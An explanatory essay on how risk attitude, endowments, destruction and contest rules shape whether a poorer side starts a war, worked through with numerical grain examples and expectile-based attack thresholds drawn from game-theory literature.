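# Risk attitude and the decision to start a conflict

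## The choice between peace and a gamble

Risk attitude is an actor's preference between a sure amount and a gamble. Economists developed the idea for choices about money. Political scientists use it to study how wars begin, because starting a war means giving up a fairly certain outcome for one that may be very good or very bad. An actor that likes gambles may start a war even though peace would, on average, leave it with more.

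That possibility matters most when the two sides are very unequal. In *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives*, Tembine (2026) uses it to explain why jihadists and bandits in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, attack opponents with vastly greater resources. On this account, such a group gives too much weight to its small chance of a major victory and too little to the much more likely defeat. The explanation comes from a mathematical model, so whether it holds for real armed groups depends on how well the model describes their situation and whether they like risk at all.

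### War as a lottery

The standard picture comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which treats war as a "costly lottery" and illustrates it with money. Two people have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, each keeps the agreed share. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole $100.

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For this war it is

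0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30.

The winner of the fight comes out $80 ahead and the loser $20 behind. The $30 is what a fighter would average over many identical wars, which is a slightly odd way to value a war, since a state may fight one only once in a generation. An even split pays each side $50 for certain, so fighting costs each side $20 on average.

Does that settle the matter? Only for an actor that cares about averages and nothing else.

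### Risk attitude as the shape of a curve

O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, illustrates the usual definitions of risk attitudes with a choice between $100 for sure and a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing. Both options have an expected value of $100. A risk-averse person takes the sure $100, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, and a risk-seeking person (political scientists often write "risk-acceptant") prefers the toss.

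Economists represent these attitudes with a utility function, which assigns each amount of money a number for how much the actor values it. The actor chooses the option with the higher expected utility, which is an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes rather than of the amounts of money. The curvature of the function represents the actor's attitude to risk.

Suppose an actor's utility is the square root of the money received. A sure $100 has a utility of 10, while a coin toss for $200 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × √200 + 0.5 × √0, or about 7.07, so the actor takes the sure $100. The second hundred dollars adds less utility than the first. A utility curve that flattens in this way is called concave, and an actor who has one is risk-averse.

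If utility is just the money itself, a straight line, both options come to 100 and the actor is risk-neutral.

If utility is the square of the money, the sure $100 has a utility of 10,000, and the coin toss for $200 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 40,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 20,000. The actor gambles because this utility curve is convex, meaning it gets steeper as the money increases, so the second $100 adds more utility than the first.

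Suppose the same three actors face Fearon's war. Each side starts with $20, the amount a war would cost it, so that the square root never applies to a negative number. Peace with an even split then leaves each side with $70, while war gives it an even chance of ending up with $100 or nothing.

| Utility of x dollars | Peace ($70 for sure) | War ($100 or $0) | Sure sum exactly as good as war | Choice |
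|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 8.37 | 5 | $25 | Peace |
| x | 70 | 50 | $50 | Peace |
| x² | 4,900 | 5,000 | $70.71 | War |

(Utilities can be compared within a row but not between rows.) The actor in the bottom row goes to war and gives up $20 on average by doing so. It accepts that loss because it likes the chance of $100, not because it has misjudged the odds or the costs. But an actor with a slightly weaker taste for risk would have chosen peace, and so would this one if the other side had offered it a dollar more than half. Whether such offers can prevent wars is a separate question about bargaining.

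Formulas other than a curved utility function can also represent risk attitude. Tembine's model uses the expectile, a risk-adjusted average that gives good outcomes more weight for a risk-seeking actor. O'Neill argues that risk attitude may have no clear meaning when the stakes, unlike dollars, have no natural unit.

Fearon doubts that many leaders belong in the bottom row. Such a leader resembles a compulsive gambler, willing to take a series of bets whose expected result is the end of the state and the regime, and Fearon names only Hitler as a possible exception. A simple calculation supports this doubt. An actor that values money at the square of its amount will always stake everything it owns on a fair double-or-nothing toss, and will do so again after winning. After five tosses, it has one chance in 32 of still owning anything. Leaders with such tastes at every level of wealth should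 therefore not last long, which would make them rare, but even one can be enough to start a war.

### A bad gamble and a bad peace

The actor in the bottom row chose war even though war had a lower expected value than peace, which only a risk-seeking actor would do. An actor that is not risk-seeking can also attack if its peace is bad enough that war has the higher expected value. The two cases can look identical from outside, because in both the actor starts a war it will probably lose.

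A declining power can come to prefer war without any change in its attitude to risk, because the sure amount it expects from peace has fallen. In the money example, suppose one side believes that the even split will not last, and that peace will eventually leave it with $40 instead of $70. War is still worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral actor now fights. If the side expects peace to leave it with less than $25, even the strongly risk-averse square-root actor fights.

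Political scientists call one version of this preventive war, in which a declining power attacks now because it expects a rising rival to attack it later. Fearon objects to the usual account because the rising rival should not want a war while it is still weak and so has strong reason to offer concessions. The declining power's fear of a later attack therefore does not by itself explain the war. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, lists "costs of peace" as a separate way for fully rational actors to end up in a costly conflict, alongside hidden information, indivisible stakes and time inconsistency (a promise made today may not be worth keeping tomorrow).

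Hunger, like decline, can make a gamble better than peace, although it is easier to mistake for recklessness. Suppose one group has 10 units of grain and needs 20 to survive the winter, while another group has 90. If the poorer group raids the other, it has a 10 percent chance of ending up with 80 units and otherwise loses everything. The raid would leave it with 8 units on average, less than the 10 it already has, but staying at home means certain death. The group will look risk-seeking to an observer who counts only grain, but anyone who would rather live than die would make the same choice.

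An actor's choice of an uncertain course is weak evidence of its attitude to risk. O'Neill criticizes foreign policy writers who read the British and French intervention at Suez in 1956 as a sign of risk-seeking because the alternative was more predictable. In expected utility theory, every actor, cautious or bold, takes the option with the higher expected utility, and sometimes that is the uncertain one. O'Neill illustrates the confusion with an exam question in which a risk-averse person must choose between a sure outcome with a utility of 100 and a coin toss with an expected utility of 100. The person is indifferent, because the utilities already include the dislike of risk, but students regularly answer that the person takes the sure outcome.

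Hindsight also distorts judgments about which decisions were risky. O'Neill notes that most of the decisions scholars have labelled risky are ones that somebody later regretted, and that case studies are more likely to examine Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs than his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis. To show that an actor is risk-seeking, an analyst has to compare the expected amounts from conflict and from peace, which requires an honest estimate of what peace would have brought.

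### Who starts, who wins and how hard they fight

The 10 and 90 units of grain are the two sides' endowments, the resources they hold before anyone arms or fights. We write these as R1 = 10 and R2 = 90, with a total of R = 100. If both sides keep what they have and spend nothing on weapons, they live in unarmed peace. This arrangement has real parallels. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) cites a count of 26 countries out of 196 that have no army of their own, including Costa Rica and Iceland, although seven of the 26 rely on a treaty with a protector.

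In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, each side decides at the same moment whether to declare war and how much of its endowment to turn into arms. War breaks out if either side declares it. A deviation from peace is one side's switch to war while the other keeps the peace, and peace will hold only if neither side would gain from that switch.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each side, such that no side can do better by changing only its own choice. In the earlier money example, two risk-neutral players at peace each have $70, and a player who switched to war would get $50 on average, so peace is a Nash equilibrium. If one of them is replaced by the actor whose utility is the square of its money, peace is no longer an equilibrium, even though the other player still prefers it. The new actor would gain by switching to war, which gives it an expected utility of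 5,000, compared with 4,900 from peace.

War is always an equilibrium in such a game, because once one side has declared war, the other cannot restore peace by declining to declare it too. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find conditions under which peace is also an equilibrium. Both sides then prefer peace and can settle on it if they talk beforehand. A forecast of war therefore depends on whether either side has a reason to leave peace. In their model, where both sides are risk-neutral, the poorer side is more likely to have one, so a taste for risk is not the only thing that could make the weaker side attack.

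The initiator is the side that leaves peace first, regardless of who is to blame or who wins. A country that strikes first after years of provocation is still the initiator. The Correlates of War project, which keeps the most familiar list of modern wars, separately records whether each participant in a war between states initiated it, the outcome for that participant (such as winner, loser, compromise or stalemate) and its battle deaths (Sarkees, 2023, *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*). The state that begins a dispute may not be the one that fires the first shot. Another dataset, *First Use of violent Force*, codes the initiator and target of the first violence separately from the start of the dispute.

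A forecaster can easily confuse who will start a conflict with who will win it. If the theory is right that very weak actors sometimes attack because they like long odds, most of those attacks should fail. A long list of defeated attackers would therefore not be evidence against the theory, and a model that predicts winners well may be useless for predicting who starts a conflict.

Some well-known models of conflict cover only how hard the sides fight, not whether one of them starts the conflict. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world* (2026) gives a simple example in which two players with equal endowments each divide their own between arms and production. All the output goes into one pool, and each player takes a share of the pool equal to its share of total arms. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players spend half their endowment on arms. With 50 units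 each, both spend 25 and end up with 25. A player who cut its arms to 20 would get about 24.4, and one who raised them to 30 would get about 24.5, so neither has a reason to change its spending alone, even though both would have 50 if they could disarm together. The example explains very well why conflict is wasteful, but it cannot show which player would start one, because the contest is already under way when they choose.

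Tembine's model treats the two decisions in separate theorems. One is about how risk attitude changes the arms that identical sides buy during a war, and the other is about whether a poor side facing a rich one starts a war. A result about the size of armies does not carry over to the decision to attack, because an actor may arm heavily and never attack, or attack with almost no arms.

Predicting which side of an unequal pair will attack takes several steps. The forecaster sets out what each side would get from peace and from war, adds each side's attitude to risk, and looks for the point at which one of them would rather fight. The forecaster then accounts for the sides' ability to arm and to offer each other deals. After that, the forecaster needs a reason to believe that the actor in question likes risk, a way to measure it, and a check of the prediction against experiments and the record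 of how real conflicts began.

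## Writing down what peace and war pay each side

The group with 10 units of grain may gain by raiding the group with 90, depending on how much grain a winner could carry off, how much the fighting would ruin and what the weapons would cost. Garfinkel and Syropoulos express these factors in two formulas. The formulas assume that both sides are risk-neutral, so they give a baseline for comparison with other risk attitudes.

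### Grain, arms and what survives a war

Each side divides its endowment Ri between arms, Gi, and grain to eat. In peace it eats whatever it did not spend on arms:

peace payoff = Ri − Gi.

Arms do nothing for their owner in peace, so a side that expects peace buys none and eats all of Ri.

War puts part of the grain up for grabs. A fraction σ (sigma) of each side's grain is secure, meaning that the other side cannot take it even by winning. The rest goes into a common pool, and the winner takes the whole pool. War also destroys grain. A fraction β (beta) of the secure grain survives, but only βγ of the pool does, where a lower γ (gamma) means more extra damage to the grain the sides are fighting over. On average, war pays a side

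φi × βγ(1 − σ)(R − G1 − G2) + βσ(Ri − Gi).

The first term is the side's probability of winning, φi (phi), times the part of the pool that survives. The second is the part of the side's own secure grain that survives, which it keeps whether it wins or loses.

For the running example, let σ = 0.5, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Half of everyone's grain is then secure. A war leaves 80 percent of the secure grain and 40 percent of the contested grain. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from any real war.)

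The probability of winning comes from a contest success function, the rule that turns each side's arms into its chance of victory. Garfinkel and Syropoulos use the simplest one, in which a side's chance equals its share of all the arms:

φi = Gi / (G1 + G2).

A side with twice its rival's arms wins two times in three. If neither side has arms, the model sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total endowment and includes no destruction, so an unarmed war would give each side the same expected payoff as peace.

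### Attacking an unarmed rival

Suppose both sides expect peace and neither has armed. The poorer side now considers a deviation from peace: it buys a handful of weapons and declares war. However few weapons it buys, it holds all the arms there are, so it wins for certain. The weapons cost next to nothing. The attacker ends up with the surviving pool and its own surviving secure grain, which come to

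βγ(1 − σ)R + βσRi.

For the poorer side this is 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 24 units, against 10 in peace. For the richer side it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 56 units, against 90 in peace. Only the poorer side has a reason to attack. Risk attitude has no bearing on this, because the attack can't fail. The poorer side is choosing between 24 units for sure and 10 units for sure, so even a very risk-averse actor in its position would attack.

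For unarmed peace to be an equilibrium, the peace payoff Ri must be at least as large as the attack payoff. Rearranged, the condition is

(1 − βσ)Ri ≥ βγ(1 − σ)R,

which has to hold for both sides. With the example's numbers it becomes 0.6Ri ≥ 20, so peace needs the poorer side to hold at least a third of the grain. It holds a tenth.

The condition is binding for the poorer side because either side would win the same pool by attacking, but the richer side would give up more grain that it could have eaten in peace. The richer side put most of the grain into that pool, so by attacking it would mainly destroy its own stores.

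Destruction is what makes unarmed peace possible at all in this model. If war destroyed nothing, an attacker would keep all its own grain and add the insecure part of its rival's, so somebody would always attack. Even moderate changes matter. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8, so that more of the contested grain survives, lifts the required share from 33 to 53 percent, and two sides cannot both hold 53 percent. To keep the side with 10 units peaceful, war would have to be so ruinous that only a third of the secure grain survived, or else about 94 percent of all grain would have to be secure. (The rich side could also give some grain away, a remedy that belongs with bargaining.)

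### When both sides see the war coming

The rich side can make the same calculation, so it will arm too. Once both sides expect war, each keeps buying arms until another unit would cost more than it brings in. In the example, each side stops at about 8.3 units.

At that point the surviving pool is worth 16.7 units. One more unit of arms would raise a side's chance of winning it by about 3 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 units. Keeping that unit as grain would also be worth 0.5. Half of the grain would be secure, and 80 percent of that half would survive, giving 0.4. The other half would go into the pool, where 40 percent would survive and the side would win it back half the time, giving another 0.1.

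The poorer side enters this war with equal arms and an even chance of winning. It ends up with 17.3 units if it wins and 0.7 if it loses. The average is 9.0, slightly less than the 10 it would have in peace. The richer side averages 41, far less than its peacetime 90.

The same calculation for other endowments, with the total always at 100, gives the following payoffs for the poorer side.

| Poorer side's endowment | Unarmed peace | Surprise attack on an unarmed rival | Open war |
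|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 22 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 13 |
| 40 | 40 | 36 | 21 |

When the poorer side has 10 units and its rival has 90, both prefer peace to open war. The forecast is still war, but only because attacking an unarmed rival is worth 24 units to the poorer side, which keeps peace from being an equilibrium. Both sides would be better off if the poorer side could make a binding promise not to attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos call this a short-run commitment problem.

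With 5 units, the poorer side wants war even against a rival that is ready for it. It has too little to buy 8.3 units of arms, so it spends all 5 on them, and the rich side responds by spending about 7.9. The poorer side then wins 39 percent of the time and otherwise ends up with nothing. Because war gives it 6.7 units on average, against 5 from not fighting, even a risk-neutral side would choose war, without being desperate or attracted to long odds.

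In this example, any side with less than about 8.3 units gets a higher payoff from open war than from peace. Such a side has little to lose, and nearly everything in the pool belongs to the other side. Scarcity alone can therefore make a side prefer war, even in a model with no survival threshold or taste for gambling.

### The paradox of power

A side with a ninth of its rival's wealth would still have an even chance in a war because both sides buy the same amount of arms. The gain from one more unit of arms and its cost don't depend on how much grain the buyer owns. The rich side could easily buy 50 units, but anything beyond 8.3 would cost more than it was worth. So each side buys 8.3 units, which is 83 percent of the poor side's endowment and 9 percent of the rich side's.

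Hirshleifer (1991) named this result in *The Paradox of Power*. In his account, poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting, and they often end up closer to their richer rivals than they started. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the idea in laboratory experiments in a later chapter, also titled *The Paradox of Power*. In the running example, the rich side starts with nine times as much grain as the poor side and has about four and a half times as much after an average war.

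But the poor side has also lost grain. An actor that cares about how much it eats has no reason to start a war just to improve its relative position, so the paradox does not by itself predict an attack. Beviá and Corchón (2009) point out in *Peace agreements without commitment* that Hirshleifer's model, like others, takes the war as given. The paradox explains only why the poor side's odds in a war are better than its wealth suggests.

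A very poor side cannot match a rich one because it runs out of resources, as the side with 5 units does. Even when a poor side can match a rich one, the result depends on an assumption about fighting skill. In *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, two nations fight over an outside prize and again spend equal amounts, provided the poorer one has resources worth at least a quarter of the prize. The notes call this much less surprising than it looks, because the model lets a poor nation fight as well as a rich one, or better, however poor it is. Where money buys training, satellites and air power, a unit of the rich side's spending may be more effective than a unit of the poor side's.

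### How much arms decide

That last point is really about the contest success function, and economists have several to choose from. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, give a more general version for two sides A and B:

probability that A wins = ψGA^m / (ψGA^m + (1 − ψ)GB^m).

The number ψ (psi) represents one side's built-in edge, such as better technology or favorable terrain. At ψ = 0.5 neither side has an edge, and at ψ = 0.75 side A wins three times in four if both sides have the same arms. The exponent m measures how decisive arms are. With no built-in edge, a side with twice its rival's arms wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 80 percent if m is 2. Garfinkel and Syropoulos set m to 1 and report that their results are qualitatively the same for smaller values. The results may not hold for larger values, because Hirshleifer finds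 that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one once conflict is decisive enough.

The surprise attack depends on a different feature, the leap to certain victory. Under any rule based on the ratio of arms, one rifle against none wins the war. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, regarded this as a serious flaw, because in a simple contest for a prize it rules out peace altogether: if nobody is armed, the first to pick up a weapon takes everything. His alternative makes the outcome depend on the difference between the two sides' arms:

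probability that side 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1))).

Here k measures how strongly a given lead in arms affects the result. An unarmed side still has some chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought this more realistic where there are refuges, poor information and tired victors, conditions that seem closer to an insurgency than a tank battle. In his numerical example the prize is worth 100 and k is 0.04. If neither side is armed, the first unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. That gain is worth what the unit costs, so both sides can stay unarmed and take 50 each.

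Using the same curve in the grain example, with the survival rates unchanged, makes attacking less attractive to the poor side, but still better than peace. A barely armed attacker now wins only half the time against an unarmed rival, and the poor side's attack is worth 14 units on average instead of 24, compared with 10 from peace. Peace would hold if the poor side had about 17 percent of the grain, roughly half the share that the ratio rule requires.

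A stock of old weapons does more to deter an attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos consider sides that start with some arms left over from the past, in proportion to their endowments, which use up none of their current resources. Suppose the poor side has 1 unit of old arms and the rich side has 9. The poor side's best attack is to buy about 8.2 more, which gives it a roughly even chance of winning and an average of 10.0 units, almost exactly what it gets in peace. If the stocks are 2 and 18, the best attack yields an average of only 7.4 units, so the poor side does not attack. For a rich side with 90 units of grain, 18 units of old arms are therefore enough to reverse the prediction. The surprise-attack result applies to targets with almost no defenses, which might describe an outlying village but describes few rich states.

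In the basic model, the rich side cannot keep the peace by buying arms, because the two sides choose at the same time. If the poor side were going to stay peaceful, the rich side would do better to save the money, but if it bought no arms, the poor side would attack. Arms the rich side already owns avoid this problem only because they have already been paid for.

### Which decision comes first

Beviá and Corchón let the sides declare war or peace first and choose their arms afterwards, so neither can attack by surprise. A side that declares war knows that its rival will have time to arm, so it compares peace with open war. In the grain example, the poor side gets 10 from peace and 9.0 from open war, so it keeps the peace. With this order of moves, the lowest share at which the poorer side stays peaceful drops from 33 percent to about 8 percent, even though the endowments, destruction and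 weapons are the same.

Their own model differs in other ways too. All resources are at stake, and the only waste is a fraction k of what the sides spend on fighting (this k has nothing to do with Hirshleifer's). If arms work in proportion and both sides fight equally well, the poorer side attacks when its share of the total is below

k / (1 + k)².

If all war spending is lost, k is 1 and the cutoff is one quarter. A poor side with 10 of the 100 units would then commit all 10, and the rich side would commit about 21.6. The poor side would win 32 percent of the time and end up with 21.6 units on average. It does much better than in the running example because it can win everything its rival has left. Beviá and Corchón offer this result as an explanation of why a weak country would start a war it will probably lose, a puzzle they trace to Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist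 of war.

The cutoff rises with k, so the poor side is more willing to start a fight when fighting is more wasteful. This is because the rich side, rather than the poor one, commits fewer units as waste increases. At k = 0.5, the rich side would commit about 34.7 units against the same poor rival instead of 21.6, and the poor side's chance of winning would fall from 32 to 22 percent. When k is below about 0.13, the side with 10 units no longer gains from attacking.

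In the same model, the rich side can also be the attacker, either because an advantage in arms raises the odds of winning more than proportionally and little is lost in fighting, or because the rich side fights more skillfully. If each unit of its arms counts double, the rich side, with 90 units, wins about 95 percent of the time when both sides commit everything. It then gains from attacking only if less than 5 percent of the war spending is lost. The margin is narrow because a very poor neighbor has little to take, which partly protects it from attack.

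If the sides arm first, see each other's arms and only then decide whether to fight, the grain example again ends in war. The poor side has put 8.3 of its 10 units into arms, so it would have 1.7 left to eat if it stood down, against an average of 9.0 from fighting. Garfinkel and Syropoulos show that sides with more left to live on may choose peace at this stage. In the example, a poorer side with between about 22 and 33 units would prefer peace once both had armed, although it would have attacked an unarmed rival. Both sides would foresee this and want to change how much they armed, so neither war nor unarmed peace is stable in that range.

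A forecaster needs to find out the order of moves in the actual case. The simultaneous version roughly fits raiders who can gather overnight. An army that needs months to mobilize in full view of its neighbor can't attack by surprise, so the comparison with open war is the better guide.

### What counts as peace, and how long it lasts

In all the predictions so far, peace leaves everyone with what they had. But many real settlements divide the disputed goods according to who could win a fight, so both sides have to arm for peace as well. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018) study this kind of settlement in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*. They find that when the sides choose war or peace before arming, the poorer side always prefers peace and the richer side sometimes prefers war, which is the opposite of the earlier predictions.

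The reversal comes from a different pattern of destruction, in which war does the most damage to the loser's contested goods. Most of what a poor side could win belongs to its rival and would be ruined if the poor side won, so it has less reason to arm for a war than for a negotiation. The rich side benefits from facing a less heavily armed opponent. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, likewise find that equal sides spend more on arms to guard a settlement than they would to fight, which gives both a reason to fight.

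Time matters for a similar reason. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries over two periods, in which they can trade as long as they are at peace. War ends the trade and may destroy goods, but the winner has no rival to arm against later. A peaceful settlement lasts only one period, and the countries may have to arm again before the next.

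When war is only moderately destructive and the two countries' goods are too similar for them to gain much from trade, armed peace is stable only if their endowments are unequal enough. Countries of similar size arm heavily against each other, so each would save a lot on arms by eliminating the other for good. A small country can't afford many arms and has little to gain from war, so its large neighbor can live in peace with it without spending much on arms. A forecaster who applied the one-third rule under these conditions would wrongly treat unequal endowments as the more dangerous case.

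Adding a second period does not always have this effect. When Beviá and Corchón extend their model to two periods, war breaks out under exactly the same conditions as in one. Peace never requires arms in their model, so winning in the first period saves neither side the cost of arming in the second. The prediction that the poorer side will attack is most reliable when peace is unarmed, or close to it, and the poorer side can strike before its rival has time to prepare.

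## Adding risk attitude and finding the point of attack

The surprise attack in the grain example required no taste for risk, because a few weapons made victory certain. Risk attitude starts to matter when the attacker might lose. Tembine uses the same payoffs as Garfinkel and Syropoulos and considers a poor side that declares war with no weapons on a rival that has none either. The poor side's chance of winning is then its share of the total endowment, or one in ten. (That side could also buy a few weapons first, which changes the result a great deal.)

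Winning would leave the poor side with 24 units, as in the surprise attack, and losing would leave it with only the 4 units of its own secure grain that survive. War therefore pays it

0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 4 = 6 units

on average, against 10 from peace. A risk-neutral side would stay at home. How much would a side have to like risk before it attacked?

### The expectile

An ordinary average is the point where the differences above and below it balance, once each is weighted by its probability. In the poor side's war, the average is 6. Winning yields 18 units more than that with a probability of 0.1, and losing yields 2 units less with a probability of 0.9, so the weighted difference is 1.8 on each side.

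An expectile is the balancing point when the distances above it count for more, or less, than the distances below it. The econometricians Newey and Powell introduced the idea in 1987 as a tool for statistical estimation. A number α (alpha) between 0 and 1 sets the weights, and the expectile e of a gamble is the value that satisfies

α × (expected amount above e) = (1 − α) × (expected amount below e).

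When α is one half, the weights are equal and the expectile is the ordinary average. When α is larger, good outcomes get more weight and the expectile rises. An actor who values gambles this way is risk-seeking if α is above one half and risk-averse if it is below. Cascos and Tarsia (2026), in *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality*, note that the expectile rises continuously from the worst possible outcome to the best as α goes from 0 to 1. They also contrast it with measures such as the median, which depend only on how the outcomes rank. For example, the median result of the poor side's war is 4 units however large the prize, while every expectile rises with the prize.

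The expectile also has a psychological interpretation. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, proposed a theory of choice with one more parameter than expected utility. People compare each outcome with what the gamble was worth to them beforehand, and feel elated if the outcome is better and disappointed if it is worse. The extra parameter, d, sets how much more disappointment counts than elation. (Gul calls it β, but here β is the grain that survives a war.) Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that Gul's value of a gamble is an expectile of its utilities, with α = 1/(2 + d). If each unit of grain is worth the same to the actor, the value is an expectile of the grain itself.

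Gul designed the theory to account for the Allais paradox, in which people favor certainty more than expected utility theory allows. This pattern corresponds to a positive d, which means an α below one half. The same formula can describe a risk-seeking attacker, but only with a negative d, so the Allais paradox is not evidence that such attackers exist.

### What a war is worth to an actor who likes risk

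Suppose a war pays v1 with probability p and v2 otherwise, where v1 is larger. The expectile lies somewhere between the two, so the balance condition becomes

αp(v1 − e) = (1 − α)(1 − p)(e − v2).

Solving for e gives

e = [αp·v1 + (1 − α)(1 − p)·v2] / [αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)].

For the poor side's war, which averages 6 units, the formula gives these values:

| α | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
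| Value of the war | 4.9 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 14.0 |

Peace is worth 10 whatever α is, because it is certain. The side switches from peace to war somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8.

The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of winning by α/(1 − α) and then taking an ordinary average. At α = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance. A risk-neutral actor who wrongly believed it had a 31 percent chance of winning would value the war at the same 10.2 units.

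An actor who likes long odds and an actor who misjudges them both choose to attack here, so a forecaster cannot tell from the attack alone which one attacked. Tembine's account of the attacks in the Sahel would fit either explanation.

Bellini and colleagues describe a learning process that blurs the distinction further. In it, a group revises its estimate of what a raid is worth after each raid, but moves the estimate four times as far when a raid goes better than expected as when it goes worse by the same amount. If the revisions shrink at a suitable rate and the odds stay the same, the estimate settles at the expectile for α = 0.8. The group would come to believe a raid is worth 10.2 units when its raids had averaged 6, which looks more like a mistake than a preference. The estimate also takes a long series of raids to settle, and few real groups survive that many.

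### Why a threshold exists

Theorem 14 in Tembine's paper generalizes the switch between peace and war. If war has a lower average payoff than peace, but winning has a higher payoff than peace, then there is an attack threshold, α*, somewhere between one half and 1. A side attacks if its α is above the threshold and keeps the peace if it is below.

The proof is short:

1. As α goes from 0 to 1, the multiplier α/(1 − α) rises continuously from zero without limit. The weight on victory therefore rises continuously from 0 to 1, and the value of the war rises from v2 to v1.
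2. At α = 0.5 the war is worth its ordinary average, which is less than peace by the first condition.
3. As α approaches 1 the war's value approaches v1, which is more than peace by the second condition.
4. A value that rises continuously from below the peace payoff to above it must equal that payoff exactly once on the way.

Setting the value of war equal to the peace payoff Ri gives the threshold itself:

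α* = (1 − p)(Ri − v2) / [(1 − p)(Ri − v2) + p(v1 − Ri)].

The numerator is the expected shortfall, which is how far war leaves the side below its peace payoff, averaged over all outcomes, with those above the peace payoff counted as zero. The denominator is the expected shortfall plus the expected gain, which is how far war leaves the side above its peace payoff, averaged over all outcomes, with those below it counted as zero. If the shortfall and gain are equal, the threshold is one half. If the shortfall is much larger than the gain, the threshold is close to 1.

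Cascos and Tarsia give the same ratio for gambles with any number of outcomes, which is useful because many wars end in neither victory nor defeat. Suppose the poor side has a 5 percent chance of 24 units, a 10 percent chance of a settlement that leaves it with 14, and an 85 percent chance of 4. The average is still 6, but the expected shortfall is 5.1 and the expected gain is 1.1, so the threshold is 5.1/6.2, or about 0.82. For a side that likes risk, moderate outcomes make a war less attractive even when the average stays the same.

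Tembine states the theorem for a side much poorer than its rival, but the proof uses only the two conditions, not the gap in wealth. Tembine also describes sides below the threshold as risk-averse, which is too broad, because a side with an α of 0.7 likes risk but would still keep the peace in the grain example.

### The thresholds for 10 and 90 units

For the poor side, losing leaves it 6 units short of its peace payoff with a probability of 0.9, an expected shortfall of 5.4. Winning puts it 14 units ahead with a probability of 0.1, an expected gain of 1.4. The attack threshold is

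α* = 5.4 / (5.4 + 1.4) ≈ 0.79.

At that point a unit gained counts for about 3.9 times as much as a unit lost.

Bellini and colleagues show how to find α from a single choice, which gives a sense of how large 0.79 is. The actor chooses between a sure $50 and some chance of $100, otherwise nothing, and the chance is lowered until the actor is indifferent. If each dollar is worth the same to the actor, α is one minus that chance. A risk-neutral actor is indifferent at 50 percent. An actor with an α of 0.79 would still give up the sure $50 for a 21 percent chance of $100, a bet worth $21 on average. In Fearon's money example, where peace pays $70 and war is an even chance of $100 or nothing, the threshold is lower, at 0.70.

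The rich side has no threshold α at which it would attack. It would win this war nine times in ten, but it would have 56 units after a victory and 36 after a defeat, compared with 90 in peace. An expectile can't exceed the best outcome, so even an actor with an α of 0.999 would value the war at no more than 56. The rich side would need another motive to attack, such as wanting to get rid of its rival, which these payoffs don't include.

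### How scarcity moves the threshold

The same calculation works for other divisions of the 100 units. These numbers come from putting the grain example's values into the formula, and Tembine does not report them.

| Poor side's endowment | After winning | After losing | Average | Expected gain, % of endowment | Expected shortfall, % of endowment | α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 12 | 18 | 2 | 42 | 0.95 |
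| 20 | 28 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 48 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 54 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 19 | 59 | 0.75 |

The threshold reaches 1 at one third of the grain, and above that share no attitude to risk leads to war. The cutoff for a surprise attack is also one third, because both cutoffs depend on whether a victor ends up with more than it had in peace.

Scarcity makes an attack easier to provoke, but it does not make war a better investment, because war returns 60 percent of the endowment on average in every row. A side with half as much grain has half the chance of winning the same 20-unit pool, so its average return in grain also halves. Scarcity does make the prize larger relative to what the side already has. A winner that started with 30 units ends up with 7 percent more, while one that started with 1 unit ends up with over twenty times as much. The poorer side therefore faces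 the same average percentage loss, but with a smaller chance of a proportionally larger gain, which is the kind of gamble a risk-seeking actor prefers.

The threshold is still always above one half. As the endowment approaches zero, the expected gain approaches 20 percent of the endowment and the expected shortfall approaches 60 percent. The shortfall is then about three times the gain, so the threshold approaches 0.75.

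This floor also holds when war has more than two possible outcomes. Cascos and Tarsia prove that if a gamble never pays less than zero, its expectile for any α above one half is smaller than α/(1 − α) times its average. In the model, the side keeps 40 percent of its endowment whether it wins or loses. The rest is a gamble on the pool, worth 20 percent of the endowment on average, and the side would have to value it at 60 percent for war to match peace. So α/(1 − α) must be more than 3 for any distribution of outcomes with that average. A side with an α of 0.7 would never attack in this model, even if it were nearly destitute.

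A risk-neutral side would attack only if it overestimated its chance of winning at least threefold. A side with 10 units would have to believe its chance was 30 percent instead of 10, which is much easier to imagine than a side with 30 units believing its chance was 90 percent instead of 30.

### How much the other assumptions matter

The 0.79 depends on the example's illustrative values. Each row below changes one assumption for the side with 10 units and shows how far the 0.79 moves.

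| Assumption | Average result of war | α* |
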